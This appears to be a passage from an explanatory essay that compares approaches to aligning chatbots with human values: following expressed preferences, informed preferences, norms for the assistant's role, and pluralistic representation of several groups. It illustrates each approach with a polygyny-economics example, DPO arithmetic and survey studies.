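
### Following the preferences people express

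One position is that developers should train on the choices people make. Doing so respects users' right to decide what they want and limits developers' power to impose their own tastes. On this view, the chatbot should write A.

Ordinary training would make it do so almost every time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.85. In DPO with a reward scale (β) of 0.1, training that fits this win rate exactly multiplies the odds of A over B by:

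exp(0.85 / 0.1) ≈ 4,900

If the chatbot started out equally likely to write either answer, it would now write B about once every 5,000 times, even though 30% of raters wanted B.

Counting choices also ignores how much people care. Suppose raters score the extra paragraph from −10 to 10. The 70 who prefer A find it slightly annoying and give it −2, while the other 30 think it essential and give it 8. The average is (70 × −2 + 30 × 8) / 100 = +1, so the paragraph has a positive average score even though most raters prefer the answer without it. Someone who wants to follow expressed preferences still has to choose between counting votes and averaging scores. Scores are also hard to compare between raters because people use scales differently.

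The most serious difficulty is that people can choose things they would reject if they knew more, such as an answer that is confident but wrong. Supporters of this position can reply that developers also make mistakes, which are harder to notice when there is no vote to check them against. They can also improve the choices by giving raters more time, sources to check, and a chance to change their minds. But the more they do this, the closer they come to asking what people would want if they were better informed.

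### Following informed preferences

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their behaviour from those they would have if they were rational and informed. Developers who align a model with informed preferences would want to know whether raters who preferred a response had considered what it left out.

Researchers could give all 100 raters a short, balanced account of how work and income are shared in polygynous households, then repeat the comparison. If 25 of A's supporters switched, B would win 55 to 45, and the chatbot should write B. If nobody switched, because A's supporters already knew these facts and just wanted a direct answer, the case for A would be stronger.

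The danger is that developers will claim to know what people "really" want and use this to overrule them. Nobody can observe the preferences of a perfectly informed person, and the choice of what information to give people can influence what they prefer. For example, an account of polygyny that described only the harms would probably produce more votes for B. Judgements people make later, from experience, don't settle the matter by themselves either. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recorded people's ratings before and after they had acted on a chatbot's advice, but deliberately treated neither rating as correct.

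One reasonable policy is for developers to overrule a person's preference only when they have evidence that the person would change it. If people stop preferring an answer after checking its citations, developers have good grounds for training against false citations. Without such evidence, they have no good reason to assume that someone who likes short answers would prefer long ones after more thought. This restriction makes overruling preferences less paternalistic, but it doesn't help with well-informed users who want something that would harm other people.

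### Following norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They think a system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. We judge pharmacists in a similar way. A pharmacist who gives antibiotics to everyone who wants them is doing the job badly, even though the customers may be very satisfied.

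Suppose people agree that a general assistant should answer the question asked, avoid unrequested moral commentary, and not mislead by leaving out important facts. The first two norms favour A. The third could require adding a sentence from B, because if the household's gains depend on the wives' unpaid work, an account of the economics that omits it is misleading. In that case, the chatbot should write A with that sentence, even if 95 of the 100 raters preferred A without it. An assistant built for a women's rights organisation might have a different role and write B.

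This position can explain why a chatbot should refuse to write a scam email that its user wants. But the "agreed norms" may just be norms that a company wrote. The public took part in OpenAI's survey, for example, but OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to adopt. People also disagree about what an assistant is for, so they may end up arguing about its role instead of its answers.

Gabriel suggests several ways to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. Developers could look for values that different moral traditions share, such as human rights. They could ask which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Or they could use a democratic procedure to combine different views. None of these guarantees agreement. OpenAI's more modest argument for written rules is that people can debate them. A critic can quote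 a rule and propose a better one, but can do little with a weight hidden in a reward model.

### Representing several groups

Developers can try to represent the different groups instead of looking for one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can do this. It can present the range of reasonable views in a single answer, adapt to the views of the person using it, or give different answers in the proportions found in a population.

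For the polygyny question, the first approach would give the economic advantages, followed by a short, clearly labelled section on women that people could skip. The second would give A to some users and B to others. The third would give A 70% of the time and B 30%.

Matching the proportions makes sense when researchers use a model to simulate a survey, but works badly for individual users. If the chatbot picks an answer at random, the chance that a user gets the one they prefer is:

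0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If 70% of users prefer answer A, a chatbot that always writes A would satisfy that 70%. Adapting to each user could satisfy nearly everyone, provided the chatbot can tell who wants which answer. Age or nationality would be a poor guide to what a user wants, and PRISM's data on individuals barely improved predictions.

Critics can object that developers still have to decide which groups count and how far to accommodate them. In the CoVal survey, one prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. A participant wrote a criterion about telling him to pay men more. If a group of raters wanted that answer, few people would think a chatbot should give it to them.

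Proponents of representing several groups' preferences usually say that a model should represent only reasonable views, within limits that protect other people. Those limits can't come from the groups' preferences alone, so developers also need norms for the assistant's role. Within the limits, representing several groups protects minorities better than averaging everyone's preferences does. OpenAI similarly combines fixed rules with adjustable defaults, although the company sets the limits.

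Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before adapting a model to different groups, developers also need to check that the groups disagree about values and haven't just read the question differently. A rater who preferred A because the instructions asked for a "focused" answer may have no objection to the paragraph about women.

The chatbot could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users whether they want only the economics or also the effects on women. But training it on people's immediate choices might discourage it from asking, because clarifying questions tended to lose to direct advice in Anthropic's comparisons.
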